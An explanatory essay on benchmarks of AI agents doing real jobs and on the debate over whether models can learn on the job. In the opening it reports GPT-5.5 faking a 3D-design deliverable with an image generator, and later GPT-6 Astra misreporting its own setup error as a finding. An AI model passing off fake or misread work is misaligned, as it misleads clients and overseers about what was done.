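In one project in the index, a client redesigning a bathroom supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted an accurate floor plan, furniture options and photorealistic pictures of the new room. Designers normally make such pictures from a 3D model, which the client can use later to change the tiles or move the bath. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was a malformed, untextured shape that bore little resemblance to the picture.

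Anybody who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work. To catch the problem, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around inside it. Fable 5's work on another project had a less serious fault that was also easy to miss. The client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a new stone, and Fable 5's version looked good until the judges examined the crude prongs holding the stone. The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's deliverables as examples, and no client would have accepted any of them as finished.

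Human judges are slow and expensive, so the testers tried to replace them with an agent. It opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The testers set its pass mark so that it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, roughly the share that people had passed. It then judged two models it had not judged before. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people had passed 8.3%.

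The AI judge passed 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables and people passed 15, so at least 28 of the judge's 43 passes, about two thirds, must have been wrong. For Opus 4.8, at least 25 of its 45 passes were wrong. A firm that used this judge to decide what to send to clients would send them mostly bad work.

The testers' explanation is that judging the work, like doing it, requires competent use of professional software, and agents are still weak at this. The way the testers set the pass mark probably made the problem worse. Earlier models often failed in obvious ways, so a judge could get the right total without looking closely. Newer models produce work that looks finished, and their remaining mistakes are harder to see.

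The AI judge did put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. It can therefore show which of two models is better, but not whether either is good enough to use. The critic in the worker-critic loop has the same weakness. An agent can fix only the faults its critic detects, and the critic apparently also missed GPT-5.5's fake picture.

Checking a project takes people much less time than doing it. In the original study, judges needed 11.4 minutes on average to check a project that had taken the freelancer 28.9 hours. But they had the professional's version beside them, which a real client doesn't, and much of the work they rejected was obviously bad. Mazeika and colleagues expected judges to need more time and expertise as the agents improved.

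### Can AI do the work of Epoch's staff?

The judges of freelance projects don't know the clients, so they have to guess what the clients wanted. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had less of this problem when it tested models on its own work.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how Anson Ho, a senior researcher, tried to hand some of his tasks over to AI in February 2026. It failed at all of them. Claude Opus 4.5 analysed some data and wrote an article that looked fine at first, but the article had so many problems of style and accuracy that Ho would rather have started again from scratch. He estimated a 5% chance that a model could do this task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around the end of 2028. Another agent tried to move a finished article from Google Docs to the institute's websites and got stuck on the footnotes.

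The larger test followed in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Six models had one attempt at each task, without help. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would get, plus a workspace and a Google account. Epoch marked the results against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee's work.

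The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still call this a failure in *We tried to automate Epoch*, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if a person had submitted it. Epoch can hand a task over only when the work meets the whole standard. Otherwise, someone has to read everything, find the mistakes and fix them, and the agent doesn't mark where they are.

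An agent can meet most of the requirements of a type of work and still rarely produce an acceptable result. Suppose a piece of work has ten requirements, and an agent has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently. It would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. To produce acceptable work 16% of the time, as Fable 5 did on the freelance projects, it would need an 83% chance of meeting each requirement, and to do so 90% of the time it would need a 99% chance. These figures are only a rough guide because real requirements are not independent, and an agent that misunderstands the task will miss several at once. But they show why an agent's average score can rise for a long time with little effect on how much work a firm can delegate, and why that amount may then rise quickly.

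The missing 35% also seems to be the harder part. Models did well on coding and data analysis, where the task was clear, but badly when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

In a pilot experiment, a small trial run before a full study, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models and set a token budget, the maximum amount of text that each could produce. It set the budget too low, so in 22% of the runs the model being tested could not return any answer. An experienced researcher who saw that many blanks would suspect the setup first, but Astra presented them as a key finding about the models' abilities. Even if it counted the failures correctly, its conclusion was wrong. This kind of error is harder to notice than a corrupted file, because a manager who read only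 the conclusion would have no reason to doubt it.

In the design task, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model produced a chart with too much information to make its point, while an Epoch designer given the same task drew a simple one. A designer has to work out from the examples what to leave out, as well as what Epoch likes.

Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch dropped chart-making from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. Chart-making is a small part of a job, but Epoch made the decision as an employer would, because the work was good enough to use. The 65% average therefore leaves out a task at which the best model succeeds. If Epoch had kept it as a twelfth task with full marks, the average would have been about 68%. A test that drops tasks once models can do them makes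 models look somewhat worse than they are.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard for an employee. Eleven tasks at one institute are too few to show much about office work in general, and a less demanding employer might have accepted some of the work Epoch rejected. Still, the people marking the work knew exactly what they needed it for and were not selling a model.

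In another Epoch test, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave models the single, much larger task of inventing a new method of training AI. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. This fits with OpenAI's account of its own research, where people still set the direction. However, this is only one project, and the models had to match a success because researchers publish the ideas that worked. Most human attempts to invent a training method would probably also fall short of it.

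### Why do other tests give such different results?

Models score much higher on OpenAI's benchmark, GDPval. By February 2026, its judges rated a model's work as good as or better than a professional's on 74% of tasks, when the best score on the freelance projects was 4%. The GDPval and APEX-Agents scores in this table come from Brand and Burnham, and later models have very likely improved on them.

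| Test | Work | Who judges | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly design, video, audio and 3D | Three people | A client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the professional's | 16% (July 2026) |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Experts | An expert prefers it to the professional's, or calls it a tie | 74% (February 2026) |
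| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law | An AI model | It contains the facts on a checklist | 30% (February 2026) |
| Epoch's staff tasks | 11 tasks from one research institute | Epoch | Score is the share of rubric items met | 65% (October 2026) |

Tasks take a person an average of about two hours in APEX-Agents, seven in GDPval and 29 in the freelance projects. Models did best on GDPval, so the time a person would need does not explain the differences in their results.

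The type of output explains much of the difference. GDPval tasks include writing a quotation for medical equipment from a price list, turning two investigators' notes into a report on an insurance claim, and answering an email about a pension plan. The results are mostly documents and spreadsheets, which a model can write directly. The freelance projects mostly require images, video, sound and 3D files. Some of the usual tools for this work, such as Photoshop and Fusion 360, don't run on Linux, so the agents had to use free alternatives. A human designer working under the same restriction would probably be slower and might do worse.

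The judges also answered different questions. In GDPval, experts compared a model's work with a professional's and said which they preferred. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%, so it won or tied 74%. A second professional exactly as good as the first would have won or tied 57%, assuming the same share of ties. Beating that figure is a remarkable result on tasks that take professionals most of a day. But an expert can prefer one report to another when neither is ready to send. Brand and Burnham also point out that little is known about how the experts made their choices, or whether anything kept them from favouring the report that looked better.

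The freelance judges had to decide whether a client would accept the work, which is closer to what an employer needs to know. But the professional's score is 100% by definition. The published results don't show how often a second freelancer, working from the same brief and unable to ask the client questions, would have matched the first. In design work that figure could be well below 100%, in which case an automation rate of 16% would be closer to human performance than it appears.

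The tests also differ in how much the worker has to find out. GDPval tasks and freelance projects come with the necessary information and little else. In APEX-Agents, which the recruitment and data company Mercor built, an agent has to find the right documents in a folder that also holds duplicates, half-finished work and files about other clients. One task is to value the payments that a company's shareholders would get if it became a property trust, using a folder that includes papers about unrelated companies. This is more like working in an office, and it may be one reason why scores were lower on APEX-Agents even though its tasks were shorter. Another reason is that Mercor used AI models to make the tasks harder. A junior banker's ordinary tasks have not been made harder in this way, so the 30% is not the share of a junior banker's work that a model can do.

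APEX-Agents uses an AI judge, but this is less of a problem than it was for the freelance projects. About nine in ten answers are text, and the judge only has to check whether they contain particular facts, which is much easier than inspecting a 3D model. OpenAI also built an automatic marker for GDPval, but does not treat it as a full substitute for human experts. The marker agreed with the experts about five percentage points less often than they agreed with one another.

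Agents' Last Exam is meant to cover a wider range of occupations. It seems to be the test described in The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (2026), which reported in July that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had tried popular models on job tasks from more than 50 industries and that all scored below 25%. That is close to the result on the freelance projects at the time, although the two tests were set up separately. The low freelance scores are therefore harder to blame on design and video work alone.

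In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for seeking broad coverage by choosing fields according to their share of the economy or from the official list of occupations. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading, where they expect the best models to be worth their price. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November, despite doing badly at software engineering. This choice of fields makes sense for investors who want to know where the money will be. It is less useful for judging whether models can replace workers, because most people don't work in those fields and many jobs could be at risk from cheaper models.

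An average over many occupations is not much use to a particular employer. The Remote Labor Index covers both podcast editing and floor plans, but a podcast editing firm could already have given some of its work to an agent in 2025, while a firm that draws floor plans would still have had to redo most of what an agent produced in July 2026. Both would do better to follow Epoch's example and test a dozen of their own tasks, with the people who use the results as judges.

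### After the work is delivered

All four tests in the table stop when the agent hands in its work. In the freelance projects, the person who had done the job supplied the brief, and the researchers checked that it was complete. The original client may have been much vaguer. A freelancer often has to find out what the client wants, show a draft, and revise it after learning that the client meant something else. An agent in these tests can't ask questions, and nobody returns its work with comments. The scores could therefore be too high, because someone has already clarified the brief, or too low, because one round of comments might have fixed a project that failed.

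Brand and Burnham conclude that even a perfect score on these benchmarks would not mean AI had automated whole professions. They expect such AI would change professions as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking. This seems right, though it leaves open how many people firms would need to plan and check the work.

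Longer trials are beginning to appear. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes one that lasts a simulated nine-hour day, but a job lasts much longer. At 2,000 hours a year, a full-time freelancer would complete about 70 projects of the average length in the Remote Labor Index. By the seventieth, the freelancer would know which clients change their minds, which file formats the printer rejects and which of their own habits cause complaints. In the tests, the agent starts each project with no experience of earlier ones, so the scores can't show whether an agent that fails 84% of its projects at first would still fail as many after a year of work.

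## Why do models not gain experience from their work as people do?

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025) that firms still pay people for work that models seem able to do in large part because models can't learn from their work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can.) Patel still thinks the problem is real, but he has since changed his mind about how long it will last.

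### The argument of June 2025

Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to do production work for the podcast, such as tidying automatic transcripts, picking clips to post and helping draft essays. These are short tasks that start and end with text, so they should suit a language model. He rated the results five out of ten and kept paying a person to do the transcripts, because a person could learn what he liked.

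The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Employees are worth having mainly because they build up context, study their own failures and improve with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. A model's weights do not change through its work.
3. A model therefore stays at about the level it had on its first day, however long a firm uses it.

Users can write better instructions for a model, but Patel doubts that this amounts to teaching. A child learns the saxophone by playing it, listening and adjusting. Suppose a teacher instead sent each student away at the first mistake and wrote down what had gone wrong. The next student, who had never held a saxophone, would read the notes and try to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

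Models learn within a session. When Patel wrote essays with one, its first few paragraphs were bad and he rewrote them. With his versions in its context window, the model began to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Automatic summaries preserve only part of what a model has learned. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid hard-won improvements it had made with Patel because the summary had left out the reasons for them.

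Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, said on the podcast that white-collar tasks should be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled. In response, Patel guessed that if progress had stopped that June, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Neither estimate was based on a calculation, and losing close to a quarter of office jobs would still be an enormous loss.

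The first premise is true of some jobs and much less true of others. Employers hire temps and freelancers for what they can do on arrival. An editor who has worked on one show for years is valuable mostly for what they have learned there. Patel employs people like that, which may make the premise look more general than it is.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) argues that what AI laboratories buy shows they expect models to go on learning badly on the job. An industry has grown up to supply them with practice environments, in which models rehearse using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People don't need a separate training phase for every program they may one day use, and Patel reasons that models wouldn't either if they were about to learn on the job. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a company that expected the problem to be solved in two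 years would still want to sell spreadsheet skills in the meantime.

Patel made a better argument that December, which was that people are useful because they pick up small tasks without needing a training programme for each one. At a dinner, a biologist described examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel agreed that it could be done, but said nobody would build a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the laboratory's next small task.

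### What practice is worth

Economists call improvement through repetition learning by doing. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, described it in 1936 after finding that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. The usual formula, the learning curve, is

time for the *n*th repetition = first time × *n*^(−*b*)

where a larger *b* means faster learning. As an illustration, suppose a task takes a person 10 hours the first time and 20% less with each doubling, which makes *b* about 0.32. An agent always needs 4 hours. The person takes 8 hours on the second repetition, 6.4 on the fourth, 5.1 on the eighth and 4.1 on the sixteenth. From the 18th repetition the person is faster than the agent. Counting all the hours spent so far, the person catches up only after about 50 repetitions.

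For a weekly task, 18 repetitions take about four months, so an employer who compared the person with the agent in the first week would draw the wrong conclusion about the rest of the year. But an employer also cares about cost, and getting faster does little to protect a worker against a cheap agent whose work is good enough to use. If the agent's four hours cost $40 and the person earns $50 an hour, the person is cheaper only if they finish the task in under 48 minutes. On the same curve, reaching that speed takes more than 2,500 repetitions, or 49 years of weekly practice.

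The comparison changes if the agent's work needs correcting every time. If a colleague on the same pay spends three hours fixing each result and never gets quicker, the agent's work costs $190 each time, and the person is cheaper from the 21st repetition. Patel's complaint is of this kind, since the models were fast but kept making mistakes that his editors had stopped making.

The agent's time would not stay at 4 hours for years either, because developers release new versions. If next year's version needed 2 hours, the person would need 149 repetitions to match it, nearly three years of weekly practice. A new version could also make fewer mistakes, but it is much less likely to have learned how one firm likes its reports.

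The reason is mostly cost. If a laboratory spends $1 million on training a model in a skill, each use costs a cent when customers use the skill a hundred million times, but $2,000 when only one firm needs it and uses it 500 times. Training can therefore be extremely inefficient and still pay for itself on common tasks. Patel accepts this, and thinks it explains why the laboratories earn so much from models that learn slowly. Whether training would pay for itself in a particular job depends on how much of the job consists of tasks that thousands of other firms also have, and nobody seems to have measured that.

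### Why not let the weights change?

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while it works, but Patel describes obstacles to this in two essays from June 2026. The first is that training needs a great many examples, because each one changes the weights only slightly. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as many. People therefore have much higher sample efficiency, meaning that they need far fewer examples to reach a given level.

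Comparing a child's learning with a model's is not entirely fair, because a child also sees, hears and touches things, and evolution has shaped the brain that does the learning. Patel answers that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else, so the extra sensory data can't explain the difference. The human genome is about 3 gigabytes, too small to hold anything like the weights of a leading model, which take up terabytes. He also notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if all sixteen years before that count as training, he estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

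Bigger models learn more from each example, but Patel argues that size alone won't close the gap. He relies on the Chinchilla study, a 2022 paper from DeepMind, which fitted a model's error in predicting text, *L*, to its number of weights, *N*, and the number of tokens it trained on, *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

The first term is error that no model can remove. The second shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows. In a model that makes the best use of its computing budget, the second term is β/α times the third. With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this ratio is 0.82. An infinitely large model would have no second term, so the third could grow to 1.82 times its size without making predictions worse. The data could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel puts this factor at roughly ten and the gap between models and people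 at thousands to millions.

The formula describes errors in predicting text, though, a task at which people would be far worse than models. It shows that making this kind of model larger would not let it learn to predict text from very little data. But the formula can't be used to estimate how many examples a model would need to learn a client's taste. That number may depend more on what the model already knows.

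The second difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages old skills. It happens because training spreads what a model learns across its whole network, so the weights behind one skill also serve many others. Researchers first saw this forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, contrasts these shared weights with the brain, where the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in patterns that overlap little, and the neocortex changes slowly. Developers can protect old skills by mixing old examples in with the new ones, but this makes each update more expensive.

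Google has tried to imitate the brain's arrangement with Nested Learning, in which some layers of the network change fast and others slowly. Its test model, HOPE, did better than standard models of its kind on several benchmarks, but it was roughly a thousandth of the size of a leading model. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the design was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Nobody had shown a system that could learn as people do, which in Liu's view would also require it to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

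Even with a method that prevented forgetting, one user would give a model little to learn from. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the other June essay, gives the example of Cursor Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from use. It gets more than 400 million requests a day, and the feedback on each is only whether the programmer accepted the edit. An employee might get ten comments a day from a manager, each about something different. At that rate, the employee would have to work for 160,000 years to get as many pieces of feedback as Cursor Tab gets in a day.

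In programming, laboratories make up for models' slow learning by giving a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and seeing which attempts pass the tests. Patel calls such work "grindable". Court cases and elections aren't grindable, because their results may take months or years and nobody can rerun them with one thing changed. A task can therefore be verifiable without being grindable, as with an election, where it is easy to check who won but impossible to practise a thousand times.

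Learning within the context window avoids most of these problems, since a few examples are often enough and no weights change, but it takes a lot of memory. In Llama 3 70B, an older open model from Meta, each token in the window takes 320 kilobytes, so a million-token window would take 320 gigabytes for one user, though newer designs store it more compactly. Training stored the equivalent of 0.075 bits in the model's weights for each token of text, about 35 million times less per token. Patel thinks this compression is also part of what makes learning useful, because people get better at a job by keeping a few insights and forgetting most of what happened.

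He describes one way to move such insights into the weights, called on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, the model with the full session in its context window is the teacher, and the same model without the session is the student. Training adjusts the student's weights until it makes the same predictions as the teacher. Nobody has to write a test for the work, and the student should keep only what changes its behaviour. Patel expected something along these lines by the end of 2027, with a user giving a thumbs up or down after each week's work. But Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, pointed out at Davos in January 2026 that safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after it has passed them. Firms accept a similar risk with employees, who also change after they are hired, but one employee's bad habits don't appear in every office at once, as a model's could.

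### Is it enough to save the context?

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, responded to Patel's first essay. Mowshowitz agreed that models can't yet learn as people do, but thought that firms could get most of the benefit in other ways. If a few paragraphs in Patel's style are enough to make a model useful, Patel could start every session with a collection of them. If an agent keeps undoing an improvement, somebody can add a code comment explaining the improvement, as programmers already do for one another.

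Mowshowitz thinks the saxophone comparison also leaves out some of a model's advantages. The notes can run to millions of words, and the teacher can send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as many times as it takes. The student can also write a program that plays the saxophone through a robot. A firm wouldn't have to make the model resemble an employee if it could reorganise the work around what the model does well.

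Patel's own figures partly support this reply. At 2,000 words an hour, an employee hears and reads about two million words in six months of full-time work, or somewhat under three million tokens. Claude's context window holds one million, so six months of conversations and documents could nearly fit, although accuracy falls as the window fills. However, much of what an employee notices never becomes text. An hour of video takes about a million tokens, so six months of watching a screen would take about a billion.

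Mowshowitz also thinks the comparison with employees is too generous to the employees. Many firms hire people who won't be worth their salaries for years, and an American doctor needs college, four years of medical school and four more of residency. Hardly anyone has put that kind of effort into adapting a model to one position. This seems right, but firms had good reason not to make that effort in 2025, when a better model was always a few months away. They would also have to repeat some of the work for each position, which is the expense Patel's macrophage example illustrates.

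Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, raised an objection that may be more important. He agreed that learning on the job matters, but thought models were failing at most useful tasks for other reasons. In software, they couldn't match a person given three hours, usually because they were confused or bad at acting as agents. The results on freelance projects fit this explanation better than Patel's. A professional who is new to a client doesn't hand over a fake 3D model, so lack of experience with the client would not have been the main problem.

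The professional, however, had years of experience with earlier clients. Training is supposed to give a model the equivalent, and this has worked much better for programming than for 3D design. As models improve at what any newcomer to a firm should be able to do, more of the remaining difference between them and the firm's own staff will come from what the staff have learned there. Patel's argument could therefore matter more in a few years than it did when he made it.

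In August 2025, according to Transformer, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, also of Anthropic, predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Both can see research that the public can't, so their confidence is some evidence that they are right. But 2026 has less than a month left, and there is no sign yet of a model that learns a job as an employee does.

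If such a model arrives, it could learn much faster than any one person because its copies could share what they learn. In the learning-curve example, a person who does the task weekly needs 19 years to reach the thousandth repetition. A thousand copies that pooled their experience could reach it in a day, and the task would then take 1.1 hours instead of 10. Patel made this point in the same essay that explained why models can't replace staff, and he thought that an AI able to learn this way might quickly become superintelligent with no further improvement in its design.

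He later argued that the first thousand copies of an AI consultant would learn a great deal, but the next thousand would mostly meet the same problems. On the curve, the first thousand repetitions save 8.9 hours per task and the next thousand only another 13 minutes. Sharing would also help least with knowledge specific to one firm, and a firm may not want its competitors to benefit from what an agent learned there. Pooled experience would therefore threaten workers first in occupations where experience at one employer carries over easily to another.

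### Patel's change of mind

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn a white-collar job as easily as a person. His example was a video editor who after six months understands Patel's preferences, the channel and its audience. In December he put human-level continual learning another five to ten years away. He also wrote that it was "super implausible" that automated AI researchers without a child's ability to learn would work out how learning should be done.

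By November 2026 Patel expected almost exactly that. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, because automated research would produce so much progress in a single year.

Models' progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. This autumn OpenAI's system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there is very little evidence that models can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved the problem without being able to do either. He thinks these abilities matter even less in AI research, where a laboratory mostly wants a method that works and can do without a theory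 of why it works.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that models are still worse than people at almost everything. He said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He expects research that starts narrow to produce generally better models, with as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Models would gain the ability to learn on the job as a result.

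This depends on AI research being verifiable. Patel's main example is a model's error on text it has not seen in training, which a computer can calculate and researchers have long used to guide pre-training. For the abilities that models lack, he suggests measuring how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or testing whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He also argues that good methods tend to spread. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also worked for images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programming.

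Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answered, objected that somebody has to define a measure before a machine can improve on it. If the measure is poor, a system can cheat by raising its score without improving its ability. Wu wrote that turning vague goals into ones a system can pursue without gaming them is "most of the game of making AGI", and it takes data and practice environments that Patel assumes AI will simply supply.

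Patel replied with a study he did with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial text. AI researchers can do both without being experts in anything else, and an automated researcher presumably could too.

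That is a fair answer for pre-training, but his June essay makes it less convincing for later training. He wrote there that teaching a model each professional skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to produce examples and write marking schemes. Such skills are the vague goals that Wu had in mind. It is also hard to see what quick measure would show that an AI had become a better editor for a particular show. Mastering a new video game is the closest of his proposals, but a game has a score and can be restarted.

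The direct evidence is mixed. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic was on well-specified tasks, and the agents that Epoch AI asked to invent a training method fell far short of people. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI research within a few years. This would make experiments far easier, but Lambert does not think it would make the models "dramatically different in nature". If so, models may not learn on the job until somebody has a good idea for how they could, although people could test such ideas much sooner.

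### How much are these forecasts worth?

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI researchers could keep making large gains with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Kokotajlo expects models' inefficient learning to "melt away relatively quickly" once research is automated, but Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident of that. Both would probably expect many jobs to change long before full automation, which requires much more than replacing some of the staff in one occupation.

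Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts like these with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that assuming their six-month promises would take six to eighteen months would have worked fairly well. Todd was more optimistic than most but still predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

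This is a good reason not to dismiss short timelines as hype. If Amodei's Davos forecast for software engineering also took three times as long as he predicted, it would come true no later than January 2029, which is still soon for anyone starting a degree. But test scores measure the kind of progress that has been fastest, and eighteen months is a short record. In December 2025 Patel wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but more useful only at the rate the pessimists predicted.

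Revenue is a better guide to usefulness, and Patel was too cautious about that as well. He expected models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic had already reached a combined yearly rate of $100 billion in July 2026. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of that year. Customers are evidently finding uses for models that don't learn on the job.

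The latest round of forecasts also contains less independent evidence than it seems to. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their timelines in response to METR's report on Anthropic. If that one report overstates the acceleration, their new timelines will all be wrong in the same direction.

None of these dates is a forecast of employment. In June 2026, Patel said he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than it was at the time, largely because AI makes their work more valuable. He said this before he shortened his timelines, but the bet is compatible with the shorter timelines if engineers are still doing something in 2028 that the models can't.

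## Do notes, memory and further training let models improve on the job?

Agents with some kind of memory get better at repeated work, but much less than they could. In the most careful test of 2026 on realistic tasks, the best system achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. Notes help mainly when the same kind of task comes back. Training on records of work can also help with unfamiliar tasks, but someone has to supply a teacher or marked examples. Patel's claim that a model stays at its first-day level is therefore too strong for an agent that keeps notes, though the improvement is patchy.

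### Three places to keep experience

The simplest remedy is to leave earlier work in the context window. After each task, the scaffold keeps the whole conversation, including the agent's mistakes and any corrections, and adds the next task. The agent loses nothing until the window is full, when the scaffold has to drop or summarise something. If each task adds 20,000 tokens, a million-token window holds 50 tasks, which might be a few weeks of somebody's work. The model must also process the whole history at every step. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million tokens, each step with a full window costs $8, before any discount for repeated text.

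With text memory, the agent writes notes to files during a task or just after it, and the files survive when the session ends. At the start of the next session, the scaffold loads a few of the notes, and the agent searches the rest for whatever seems relevant. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, according to *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an account of memory research at Anthropic by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The agent loses every detail and reason it did not write down. The files cost almost nothing to store, but the agent uses tokens to write, search and tidy them. A person can also read the notes and correct them.

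Some systems also revise the notes between sessions, a process the industry calls dreaming. A model rereads the records of past sessions, compares them with the notes, and rewrites what is wrong or badly organised. Dreaming can combine what several agents learned, whereas the usual summary of a long conversation covers one agent's work in one session (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The remaining option is to change the weights. A developer collects records of the agent's work and needs some way to tell good work from bad, such as a test, a marking scheme or a stronger model that shows what it would have done. Training then adjusts the weights, or a small set of extra weights added to the model, and the new version replaces the old one. What it learned takes up no space in the context window. But the weights don't keep the individual cases as separate records, nobody can read them to see what the model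 learned, and the training may damage older skills. The computing time also costs money, and the marked examples may cost more.

### How to tell whether an agent has learned

A high score does not show that an agent has learned anything, because it may have been just as good on its first day. To find out, researchers run the same agent through the same sequence of related tasks twice, once keeping its memory and once wiping it before every task. The difference between the two average scores is the gain. Dividing it by the most the agent could have gained makes it possible to compare different kinds of work:

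normalised gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Suppose one agent averages 90 out of 100 both with and without its memory, so its gain from memory is zero. Another averages 55 with memory and 40 without, a gain of 15 out of a possible 60 points, or 25%. An employer would still choose the first agent, at least for now, but only the second benefits from its experience. Rising scores over time would not prove that an agent is learning either, because the later tasks might be easier. The first agent could go from 80 to 100 without learning anything, and a copy with its memory wiped would do the same.

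A gain can also be less useful than it looks. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a 2026 paper on evaluating such systems, sets stricter conditions.

An agent's improvement should last through delays and unrelated work, the agent should be able to revise what it learned when the world changes, and what it learned should help with new cases.

### What the tests on realistic work found

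*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain in six kinds of work: software engineering, database queries, sales forecasting, disease forecasting, monitoring radio signals and poker. Each contains something an agent can discover only by doing the work, and two or three experts in the field checked that the tasks were realistic and learnable. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about a shop's product reviews, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers this needs fewer queries, which raises its score. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what the agent learned is no longer true.

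The researchers compared plain context, which keeps the whole history in the context window, with several memory systems. With the notepad, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each task. Claude Code works in one long conversation that it summarises when necessary.

| System | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a run |
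|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
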